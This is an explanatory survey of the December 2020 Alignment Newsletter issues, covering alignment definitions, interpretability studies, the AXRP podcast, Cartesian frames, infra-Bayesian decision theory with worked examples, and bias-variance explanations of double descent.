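# AI alignment in December 2020: Alignment Newsletter issues 127 to 130, infra-Bayesianism, NeurIPS and the OpenAI departures

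## The newsletter and what its December 2020 issues contained

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah founded it in 2018 and wrote most of it. Readers cite issues by number, so AN #127 is the 127th. Issues 127 to 130 came out in December 2020, when the field was still small enough that most people in it could know most of the others.

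Shah started the newsletter as a PhD student at Berkeley and later became a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to the *Alignment Newsletter* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The newsletter grew out of weekly emails he had been writing for colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018. By December 2020 each issue carried a notice that the views were Shah's own and not DeepMind's.

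An ordinary issue opened with a few highlights, the items Shah thought other researchers most needed to know about. More summaries followed under headings such as interpretability, forecasting or AI governance, then a short news section listing jobs, workshops and contests. Robert Miles recorded an audio version. Summarisers signed their summaries and usually added a separate signed opinion underneath, so readers could tell a paper's findings from the summariser's view of them. Sometimes two people gave opinions on the same paper and did not quite agree.

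The readership figures closest to December 2020 are from April 2021, when Shah (2021), in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, counted 2,443 subscribers. About 39% of them, or roughly 950 people, opened a typical issue. Two years earlier the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and Shah guessed then that only 100 to 200 of them could be safety and policy researchers. The newsletter was tiny by most standards but very widely read for its field.

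The newsletter was also personal. Shah wrote in the same retrospective that he had come to summarise fewer articles at greater length, and that he chose them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would pick quite a different set, and he asked readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. A topic may therefore be missing from the December issues only because Shah had not got round to it or had not yet understood it.

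### Alignment and existential safety

AN #128 defines AI alignment as getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Trying is called intent alignment, and succeeding is called impact alignment. Shah took these definitions from an essay by Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI. A system that tries to do what its user wants but fails is intent aligned but not impact aligned.

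AI existential safety is about keeping AI from wiping out humanity or causing something equally bad or worse. It is narrower than AI safety in general, which also covers risks such as self-driving car crashes. Critch held that alignment is not enough to guarantee existential safety. Alignment research tends to focus on one human and one AI system, but the world will have many of each, and many systems that each serve their owner faithfully could still collectively do terrible damage. Shah accepted the distinction but was much more optimistic than Critch about how well ordinary governance would cope.

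### The four issues

The issues appeared about a week apart.

| Issue | Week of December 2020 | Lead | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN #127 | First | Cartesian frames, a formal way to divide the world into an agent and its environment | None |
| AN #128 | Second | Critch's ranking of research areas by their value for existential safety | Interpretability, explanations of AI decisions, AI forecasts, protein folding, image recognition |
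| AN #129 | Third | Double descent, a puzzle about why larger neural networks can make fewer errors | Imitation learning, military testing, a forecasting tool, a database of AI incidents |
| AN #130 | Fourth | A new podcast and two reviews of the field | Three podcast episodes, governance grants, a workshop on formal verification |

Unlike the other three issues, AN #127 consists of a single long summary, which covers Scott Garrabrant's sequence of posts on Cartesian frames. Shah gave a whole issue to one summary only when he considered the topic detailed and important enough.

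AN #128 is closer to the usual mixture. After Critch's essay, it covers two studies that bear on whether people can understand what an AI system is doing. In the first, *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, and continually estimates how well the game is going. The team built an interface that traces this estimate back to features inside the network. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the interface helped explain why. In one case, the agent could not see the platforms below it from the top of a jump, did not move right fast enough, and missed its landing.

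An edit to the agent was more convincing than the diagnoses. The researchers found a feature that seemed to recognise buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards, and set it to zero. The edited agent then failed far more often because of buzzsaws and no more often for other reasons, as expected if they had interpreted the feature correctly. They also proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is diverse enough. The contributor who summarised the paper, signing as Robert, found this plausible but pointed out that testing it elsewhere would require a measure of how interpretable a feature is.

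The other study, by Zana Buçinca, Phoebe Lin and colleagues, gives reason for caution about how researchers test explanations. Participants worked with an AI system that estimated the nutritional content of food from photographs. To explain an estimate, the system showed some of them similar pictures and others a list of the main ingredients it had identified. When the task was to guess what the system would decide, people trusted the similar pictures more, though both groups guessed equally well. When the task was to judge the food themselves with the system's help, people trusted the ingredient lists more but did better with the pictures, because the pictures made them more willing to overrule the system when it was wrong.

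Help from the system raised accuracy from below 50% to around 70%, and explanations raised it further, to slightly under the system's own 75%. How much people trusted each kind of explanation was a poor guide to which kind was more useful. Flo, who wrote the summary, was unsure whether the researchers had used a real AI system or written the examples by hand, and doubted that the difference between the two kinds of explanation would hold in other settings.

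The rest of AN #128 covered progress in AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold had reached a median score of 92.4 in CASP-14, an assessment of protein structure prediction in which 90 is informally considered competitive with laboratory methods. Shah, who disclosed a conflict of interest as a DeepMind employee, called the result astounding but said it hadn't changed his expectations much. Deep learning had already beaten people at Go, Dota and StarCraft, and he saw protein folding as another task that humans had worked hard at but had not evolved to do. Asya, another contributor, found the result more informative, because a system this close to earning money suggested that machine learning research might soon pay for itself.

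Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the transformer, the network design behind large language models, to images by cutting each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The method fell short of the best existing systems when trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, but beat them with a quarter of the computing power when trained on 300 million images. The issue also pointed readers to a collection of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a forecasting tournament on AI progress with up to $50,000 in prizes.

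The smaller items in AN #129 tend to be more practical. In one, Shah summarised Sean McGregor's announcement of the AI Incident Database, which records failures so that other people can avoid repeating them, an idea borrowed from aviation and cybersecurity. The database already held over a thousand incidents, including self-driving car accidents and wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition.

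Ought, a research organisation, was building Elicit, a forecasting tool for questions where past statistics are little help. Shah's example was whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade* if President Trump appointed a new justice. A forecaster splits such a question into smaller ones, estimates a probability for each, and combines the estimates. Elicit already helped with the numbers, and Ought now wanted the language model GPT-3 to suggest the smaller questions. Shah liked the idea but said he was not totally clear on how it related to alignment. He did note that it resembled iterated amplification, an alignment proposal that also depends on breaking questions into parts.

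The item on military AI was *Building Trust through Testing*, a report by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues with 11 recommendations for how the US Department of Defense should test AI systems before relying on them. These included more adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and exercises that test people and machines as a team. Nicholas, who summarised the report, thought it plausible that the US military would carry out the final stages of deploying AGI, much as the Manhattan Project took over the last stages of building the atomic bomb. If so, the department's testing habits could matter a great deal. Nicholas mainly worried that secrecy would hide useful safety research from everyone else. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where the newsletter also appeared, replied that secrecy might help if it kept dangerous information from spreading.

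The issue covered one more technical paper, by Voot Tangkaratt and colleagues, on learning a skill from demonstrators who make mistakes. Their method trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from noise and uses its output to reward a learning agent. Nobody supplies the right labels, and a classifier trained on its own guesses can become overconfident, so they trained two models, each producing training data for the other. The method beat several rivals on noisy data, but Zach, the summariser, complained that they had not compared it with simply copying the demonstrators, which might already remove a reasonable amount of the noise.

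AN #130 was mostly about the field itself, but one item covered Luke Muehlhauser's account of how Open Philanthropy, a large funder, chose its grants in AI governance, the work of identifying and enforcing norms for AI. Open Philanthropy was interested in a future where AI is as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. The difficulty, Shah explained, was that for most intermediate goals nobody could say whether reaching them would be good or bad. For example, stricter safety regulation in the United States and Europe might help, but it might also shift development to countries with lower standards. A funder that relies on a few huge successes needs grants whose good outcomes outweigh the bad ones, and here the two could cancel out. Open Philanthropy had therefore kept to goals that looked neutral at worst, such as training and advice, building up the field, and research into which goals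 are worth pursuing.

### AXRP and the argument about tasks

The new podcast was AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Daniel Filan, a PhD candidate at CHAI, launched it that December with interviews about research papers and why they matter. The first three guests, Adam Gleave, Shah and Critch, were also CHAI researchers, as CHAI noted in *EA Organization Updates December 2020*.

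Critch's episode concerned an AI system that serves several people with different beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had proved that if people share beliefs, any reasonable way of combining their preferences amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Critch's paper proved that when beliefs differ, any policy that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off must still maximise a weighted sum, but the weights shift over time towards the people whose beliefs predict events better. For example, if two people start with equal weights and an event occurs to which one had given a probability of 80% and the other 20%, the first person's weight becomes four times the second's.

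Both would agree to this arrangement in advance, since each expects to be right. But people with mistaken beliefs later lose influence over what the AI does for them. Shah reported this unfairness as an unfortunate result of pursuing cooperation as far as possible, and said that he had not fully understood Critch's reasons for the work until he heard the episode.

In his own episode, Shah discussed his research on learning human biases, then disagreed with Filan about what AI systems should be for. Shah wanted intelligent systems that try to help their users. Such a system would learn what people care about by asking questions and watching what they choose, though this would probably take much less than a fifth of its effort. Filan preferred to give a superintelligent system a well-defined task, such as building a thriving city.

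Filan had three reasons. With a defined task, researchers can say clearly what their goal is and whether they are getting closer to it. They can also start with easy tasks and move to harder ones as AI becomes more capable, whereas "make my life better" is a single fixed task that demands a lot of ability from the start. And it seems easier to tell whether an AI has built a good city than whether it has improved someone's life in general.

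Shah rejected the last of these. He said that people can tell good personal assistants from bad ones, and he saw no reason why a general improvement in one's life should be so hard to judge. He did not concede the other two during the recording, but in AN #130 he wrote that he broadly agreed with them and had been "somewhat talking past" Filan. He agreed that individual systems should specialise, and that most of the field at least appeared to be aiming at AI that could optimise a person's entire life, or even humanity's condition. He called this aim "weird and probably not the right thing to do."

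That is a large concession, but Shah kept the claim he cared about, that the method of training should be general. He argued that helpfulness is the same idea whatever the job, so if researchers found general techniques for training systems to be helpful, they could use them to make a financial adviser or any other specialised system, each trying to help within its own work. Filan's first two points don't count against this, only against a single AI with a brief to improve everything, which Shah no longer defended, if he ever had. This is Shah's account of his own debate with Filan, who might have described their disagreement differently.

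A sentence in the next Alignment Newsletter, AN #131, is closer to Filan's view. In it, Shah described the goal of alignment as working out how to build an AI with superhuman ability that reliably pursues a "fuzzy but relatively well-specified task" in the way people intended. He did not mention the podcast, and he may have held this view all along.

### What the issues left out

None of the four issues summarises infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and choice that uses a set of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesian reasoning uses one. Shah did not feel he understood it well enough to summarise until Vanessa Kosoy, one of its authors, explained it to Filan in an AXRP episode dated 10 March 2021. His summary followed in AN #143, which appears in the *Alignment Newsletter* archive just before the April 2021 issues.

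The issues also do not mention the departures from OpenAI that led to the founding of Anthropic. OpenAI announced these on 29 December, after AN #130 had gone out. The next two issues did not report them either. AN #131, the last of the year, led with a paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and AN #132, of 6 January 2021, led with a problem in using debate between AI systems to find the truth. Neither had a news section, and the news in other issues was about job openings, seminars and contests.

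## Theory: Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism

Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Most theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from the world, connected to it only by observations and actions. This works well enough for a chess program, since no piece on the board can rewrite the program's code, but it works badly for a robot. A robot is made of the same material as its surroundings, other things can damage it, and some of what it needs to predict depends on what it is about to do.

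In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) objected that traditional models let an agent know its environment in every detail and never require it to reason about itself. The longer *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* lists four features of embedded agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and have parts that resemble the parts of everything else.

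Agents inside the world are usually contrasted with AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up every computable world and picks the actions that do best on average. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AIXI can do this only because its designer assumes that the true world is among its hypotheses. An agent inside the world can't rely on this assumption, because a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would have to include the model.

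Cartesian frames address the lack of a boundary between agent and world, while infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem of a world too big for the agent to model. Both belong to agent foundations, which Critch scored low for existential safety.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant proposed studying all the possible boundaries between an agent and its environment instead of looking for the true one. In a football match, for example, the agent could be a whole team, with the pitch and the opposition as its environment, or a single player, whose environment also includes the teammates. Each choice gives a different Cartesian frame for the same events.

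Formally, a Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, a set W of possible worlds, and a rule that gives one world for every pair. If the agent's option is a and the environment's is e, the resulting world is a·e. A small frame is just a table, with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option. A property of the world is a set of worlds, the ones in which it holds, and Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines four things an agent may be able to do with a property P:

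- It can *ensure* P if some row contains only worlds in P.
- It can *prevent* P if some row contains no worlds in P.
- It can *control* P if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can *observe* P if, for any two options a and b, it also has an option equivalent to "a if P holds, otherwise b".

AN #127 illustrates the first three with the atmosphere. Shah chose it because nobody thinks of it as an agent, so readers would focus on the rule instead of their intuitions about agents. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. The letters in brackets in the table describe each world in more detail. The first records whether the atmosphere traps sunlight (Y or N), and the second whether the ice melts.

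| | Ice melts | Ice does not melt |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap sunlight** | Hot (YY) | Neutral (YN) |
| **Do not trap it** | Neutral (NY) | Cool (NN) |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is Neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent Hot by not trapping it. But it controls no property of the three worlds Hot, Neutral and Cool, because it cannot both ensure and prevent the same property. It can ensure a property only if one of its rows lies wholly inside that property. Both rows contain Neutral, so any property it can ensure must include Neutral, and it cannot prevent a property that includes Neutral.

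If the worlds are instead described by their letters, the top row is YY and YN, the bottom row is NY and NN, and the rows share no worlds. "The atmosphere traps sunlight" is the property {YY, YN}. The top row ensures it and the bottom row prevents it, so the atmosphere controls it. The climate is the same under both descriptions, so what an agent controls depends on how finely someone describes the world.

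An agent can observe a property P only if every environment option settles whether P holds, whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that for some environment option e, the agent's option a leads to a world with P and its option b leads to a world without P. To observe P, the agent would need an option c that means "b if P holds, otherwise a". If P holds when c is combined with e, then c must act like b, so P fails. If P fails, c must act like a, so P holds. Either case is a contradiction, so c can't exist.

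An agent therefore cannot observe what it controls, except in the degenerate case where the environment has no options. An all-powerful agent observes nothing, and a bystander with only one option observes everything because it has no conditional plans to carry out. Garrabrant admits that this sounds backwards. "Observe" here means only that the agent can make its choice depend on something, which is much narrower than seeing or knowing it.

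Control by the environment is also not enough to make a property observable. In the atmosphere's frame, the environment alone determines whether the ice melts, but the atmosphere doesn't observe the melting because it has no option to trap sunlight only if the ice melts. If it had both that option and the option to trap sunlight only if the ice stays, it would observe the melting. It would also gain control over whether the climate is Neutral, because trapping sunlight only if the ice stays always gives Neutral, and trapping it only if the ice melts never does.

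Moving the boundary between agent and environment produces subagents. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a big red button, and the only two possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". As a team, they control whether the button gets pressed. In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment. She can ensure that the button gets pressed, but she cannot prevent it, because Bob might press it.

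The two individual frames don't determine the team's frame. Alice's and Bob's frames each show that something in the environment can press the button, but neither rules out that this is a third person, Charlie. A finer set of worlds that records who pressed the button removes the ambiguity.

The same operation gives the theory a notion of time. In chess, Alice's second move can depend on Bob's first move but her first can't, so Bob's first move isn't observable in the frame that covers all her moves. If we treat Alice's first move as a settled part of the environment, Bob's first move becomes observable for the rest of her decisions. Repeating this as the game goes on leaves Alice controlling less and observing more.

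Shah liked Cartesian frames. People in AI safety had talked for years about where to draw the boundary around an agent, but he had not seen a nice formalisation before. The link between observation and the environment's control was also new to him. He tests foundational theory by whether someone can explain its key results without esoteric notation, and here he could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems without reading most of the proofs. However, he found the general definition of a subagent so unintuitive that he left it out.

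A theorem in *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) makes that definition easier to picture. There are two simple ways to get a subagent. An agent can commit itself to fewer options, as when a driver rules out the country road, or we can take one member of a team, as with Alice. The theorem shows that every subagent comes from doing the first and then the second, though either step may change nothing.

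### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in August 2020 after five months of joint work. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote them up and filled in the proofs.

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the problem of non-realizability, which means that the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Its predictions will in time match what happens if one of the hypotheses is exactly right, but this is not guaranteed in general if none of them is.

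None of a real agent's hypotheses will be exactly true. The agent has to compute with them, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and many other complicated things. As Kosoy put it on AXRP, a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute, which is false.

The remedy is to let a hypothesis leave most of the world unspecified. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is zero but has no idea about the odd ones, which might be impossible for any computer to predict. An ordinary hypothesis must still assign probabilities to the odd bits. Kosoy and Appel instead use as the hypothesis the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are zero, whatever probabilities they give the odd bits. This set is convex, meaning any weighted average of its members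 also belongs to it.

The agent then judges a plan by its expected value under the least favourable member of the set. Economists already used such sets under the name "imprecise probability". Kosoy and Appel mainly added the connection to reinforcement learning.

An urn holds red and black balls, and the share of red balls, p, lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 if the agent names the colour of the next ball. Betting on red has an expected value of p, which is 0.4 at worst. Betting on black has an expected value of 1 − p, which is also 0.4 at worst, when p is 0.6. But if the agent puts half its stake on each colour, the expected value is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, or 0.5 whatever p is. So the agent strictly prefers the mixture to either bet. An ordinary Bayesian never would, because with a single value for p, the mixture is worth the average of the two bets and can't beat the better one.

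This preference for hedging causes problems when the agent gets evidence. Kosoy and Appel show this with an example in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". The agent could be in either of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

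Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up, which is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side that comes up is worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent then ignores what would have happened on tails, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

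The solution is to keep a constant term for each environment, equal to the expected value the plan would have collected had the coin landed the other way. This is 0.5 (half of 1) for COPY and 0.25 (half of 0.5) for REVERSE HEADS. The rewards after heads also keep their original weight of one half.

| After heads, the agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
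| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

"Tails" is again the best choice, as planned. In the full theory, a belief is a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a probability distribution, multiplied by the probability it assigned to the evidence, and a constant for the value in the branches that did not happen. For each pair, an action's expected value under the scaled distribution is added to the constant, and the action is worth the smallest of these totals.

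One reader doubted that the earlier plan should take priority, and wondered why an agent that can see the coin has landed heads should care what would have happened on tails. "Infra-Bayesianism" answers with the theory's first requirement, that an agent should not come to regret its plans just because it has learned something. An agent without this property would give something up to commit itself in advance.

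### Newcomb's problem and the limits of the trick

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega lets an agent take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. Omega has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. People who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million, and people who take both leave with $1,000. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action can cause, so it takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed.

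Worst-case reasoning alone also leads the agent to take both boxes. If the agent knows nothing about the prediction, taking one box might yield nothing, while taking both yields at least $1,000. The agent can't adopt the hypothesis "Omega predicts me correctly", because its hypotheses describe how the world responds to actions, but Omega responds to the agent's whole way of choosing.

Kosoy and Appel therefore allow Omega to predict anything, but suppose that the agent receives infinite reward whenever the prediction is wrong. They call this the Nirvana trick.

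| The agent takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as though Omega will be right, and takes one box. The agent will never see evidence against the odd supposition, because Omega doesn't make mistakes.

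Appel later said that the use of infinite reward started out as a "weird hack that happens to work", but a more natural version followed. In that version, if an event is impossible under a hypothesis, the hypothesis's set of distributions for that event is empty. The minimum of an empty set is infinity by convention, so the theory represents an impossible event as infinite reward.

The trick fails on one variant of the problem, in which both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the big one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the other. Omega may wrongly predict that the agent would take both, and leave the big box empty. The agent then never sees the big box full, so it can't prove Omega wrong. For the theory to work, outcomes must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising, a condition Kosoy calls pseudo-causality. She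 suggested on AXRP that this could be seen as a test of which problems are fair. This defence is reasonable, but transparent boxes don't seem obviously less fair than opaque ones.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Shah posted a draft of his summary for AN #143 under the introduction to the sequence. He called the theory "pretty cool" and thought it was significant progress towards understanding embedded agency, though he did not yet understand it that well or feel any wiser philosophically. The worst-case assumption bothered him because he couldn't see what made it necessary, and he suspected that an agent that assumed the best case could behave the same way after suitable changes elsewhere. Kosoy confirmed that this was true for Newcomb's problem, where an agent that plans for the best case, and expects infinite punishment if Omega errs, also takes one box.

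Kosoy preferred worst-case reasoning because it gives a kind of guarantee that best-case reasoning does not. If the true world fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn which one, then in the long run the agent will do at least as well as the worst case under that hypothesis.

Another reader objected that in the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody sensible plans their life around that. The authors replied that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, then averages over the hypotheses using ordinary probabilities. One hypothesis can cap the chance of a stroke at a low value, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. A hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything, whatever the agent does, doesn't affect its decisions, because it lowers the value of every action equally.

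I think this part of the exchange goes to the authors, with a condition attached.

 The agent has to start with enough informative hypotheses, and it needs time to learn which of them hold.

Shah was still puzzled by evidence too weak to support a firm hypothesis. If another agent chooses the odd bits and seems to favour ones slightly, a small, cautious bet on a one might seem reasonable, but an agent completely uncertain about the odd bits would not bet at all. The authors replied that the agent would also have a more informative hypothesis about those bits, so it would bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. Shah accepted the mathematics but remained confused about the philosophy.

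### Later work and real systems

A theorem in either theory holds for any system that meets its assumptions. It can show that an idea is coherent or that something is impossible, as Garrabrant did with agents that observe what they control, but it doesn't establish whether a particular neural network meets the assumptions. Shah warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a network. A Cartesian frame takes free choice as given, so nobody can apply it directly to deterministic physical laws. Infra-Bayesian agents must find worst cases over sets that no physical computer could search in full.

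A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* argued that taking embeddedness seriously would make theories of this general type irrelevant or useless. Kosoy's reason for continuing is that if researchers want to prove that a system is aligned, even in a mathematical model, they will have to deal with non-realizability somewhere.

The 2021 paper on Cartesian frames presented part of the theory to philosophers. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped it would help with questions such as when a group of rational people is itself rational. They had not yet added probabilities, so the theory could describe what an agent can do but not whether it maximises expected utility. Garrabrant also developed finite factored sets, which describe possible worlds as combinations of independent factors. The *Alignment Newsletter* archive lists AN #163 as leading with finite factored sets and their use in inferring causes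 and the order of events.

Kosoy extended infra-Bayesianism towards embedded agency. Her post on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which LessWrong's *infra bayesianism* page dates to 30 November 2021, is about how an agent should learn about a physical world that contains it. Earlier that year, she had told Filan that this mattered for alignment because what people value may not be expressible in terms of their inputs and outputs. They discussed the subject again in another AXRP episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

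The other line of work concerns how fast such agents learn. Regret is the reward an agent loses because it did not know the right hypothesis from the start, and a regret bound is an upper limit on that loss. In early 2021 Kosoy had bounds only for toy settings and planned to begin with bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A post on linear infra-Bayesian bandits followed in May 2024, and a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in April 2025. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to beginners instead of their original sequence, because the sequence's notation is obsolete.

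## Machine learning results: double descent, adversarial policies and omitted goals

In classical statistics, a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large also fits chance features of its training examples, so the best size is somewhere in between. Yet neural networks often keep improving as they get larger. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the lead item in AN #129, offers an explanation based on measuring these two kinds of error separately.

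### Bias, variance and double descent

Suppose we train the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and average the predictions. The squared bias is the squared distance between this average and the right answer. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their average. The expected squared error is the sum of the two. For example, if the right answer is 10, and half the networks predict 6 and half predict 10, the average prediction is 8. The squared bias is 4 and the variance is 4. The individual squared errors are 16 and 0, so their average is 8, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

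Fresh data is limited, so Yang and colleagues split what they had. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained one network on each half of the 50,000 training images. Half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, and subtracting this from the test error leaves the squared bias. They did this for three random splits, training six networks at each size. The network was ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, and they varied its width (the number of filters in each layer) from 2 to 64, compared with the usual 16.

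Bias fell steadily as the networks got wider, as classical theory predicts. Contrary to that theory, variance rose at first and then fell. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, ResNeXt-29 and VGG-11, and on three other image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100). The estimates look solid, since repeating the procedure on two separate portions of the data gave results that differed by about 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance. The team was less sure of its estimates for cross-entropy, the error measure most classifiers train on, because it had no unbiased estimator for them.

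Adding a falling bias curve to a bell-shaped variance curve can give a total with one of three shapes, depending on how large the variance is. The made-up numbers below use the same bias curve throughout and multiply the original variance curve by three and by six.

| | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Variance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
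| Total error | 11 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Total, variance × 3 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Total, variance × 6 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 15 | 8 |

As networks get larger, total error falls steadily if variance is low, and rises and then falls if variance is high. In between, it falls, rises and falls again, which is called double descent. Yang and colleagues mostly saw a steady fall, because bias was much larger than variance. With cross-entropy loss, they saw error rise and then fall. They saw double descent only after replacing 10% or 20% of the training labels with random ones. Wrong labels cause networks trained on different samples to make different mistakes, which raises the peak in variance enough to outweigh the fall in bias.

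This cleared up a puzzle in the earlier work. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had proposed double descent as a general phenomenon. Shah did not believe it at first because, as he explained in issue 77 of the Alignment Newsletter, their experiments changed the training method at about the point where the peak appeared. With decision trees, for example, they enlarged a single tree up to that point and then switched to averaging several trees, which would lower the error anyway. Later experiments by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues convinced Shah that he had been wrong. However, most of their results appeared only with 10–20% label noise, and it wasn't clear to him why.

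The same issue gives a small example of how label noise harms a model. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and two training points are mislabelled: (−1, 3) is labelled 3 instead of 2, and (0, 1) is labelled 0 instead of 1. A linear model with two parameters can fit both points only with the rule y = −3x₁, which predicts −3 for the new point (1, 1) instead of 2. A model with more parameters than data points could fit the wrong labels in infinitely many ways, and gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the one with the smallest parameters, which limits the harm. A model with many more data points than parameters can't fit the errors. Noise does the most harm at the interpolation threshold, where the model is only just able to fit every training example.

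### Shah's guess about facts

Yang and colleagues had attributed double descent to variance that rises and then falls as models grow, but the reason for this pattern still needed explaining. Shah guessed that real data might contain a few simple patterns that every model learns, plus many small "facts", of which each model learns as many as it has room for. If a model can learn N of F facts, the number of different possible models is largest when N is half of F, so variance might peak there.

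The guess is easy to turn into arithmetic. Say each model learns N of the F facts at random, and score each fact 1 if learned and 0 if not. A single fact then has variance (N/F)(1 − N/F), and over all F facts this adds up to N(F − N)/F. For ten facts:

| Facts learned | Possible models | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 252 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
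| 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

This is only an illustration, and it assumes the random choice that produces the hump. But it correctly shows that variance peaks in the middle and that total error still falls when there is no label noise.

The paper itself contains a result of the same form. Yang and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network whose first layer is random and fixed, with far more training examples than input dimensions. When regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) is very weak and the network has no more hidden units than inputs, its variance is γ(1 − γ), where γ is the number of hidden units divided by the number of inputs. For N hidden units and F inputs, this equals the variance in the table divided by F. The reason is similar too, since a random layer of N units passes on only N of the F directions in the input. Shah did not like having to talk about "facts" and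 hoped that someone would find a more mechanistic explanation. He also wanted to know whether variance could explain why error sometimes falls, rises and falls again as a single network trains for longer.

### Where the variance comes from

Two networks can differ because they saw different examples, because their labels contained different errors, or because training started from different random parameters. Yang and colleagues measured the combined effect of these sources. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, NeurIPS 2020) separated them mathematically for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns.

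Earlier explanations of the double descent peak contradicted each other, because the peak seemed to come from either the data or the starting parameters, depending on which source of randomness a researcher accounted for first. Adlam and Pennington showed that it comes from the interaction between them. Suppose the data and the starting parameters are each a coin flip, and a network's answer is 1 too high if the coins match and 1 too low if they don't. Neither coin alone explains the error, because fixing one and averaging over the other gives exactly the right answer.

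Averaging over either source should therefore remove the peak. The averaged networks can share the same data but have different starting parameters (an ensemble), or they can be trained on different samples (bagging). Either way, averaging k networks divides the interaction term by k. Adlam and Pennington's simulations agreed with this. They also found that label noise makes the peak worse but does not cause it, since in their model without regularisation the variance becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold even when every label is correct. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' failure to see double descent on clean data, where a peak may exist but be too small to show in the total. However, Shah's guess of "half the facts" probably can't account for both peaks, because the one at half the input dimension appears when data is plentiful, while Adlam and Pennington's depends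 on the amount of data.

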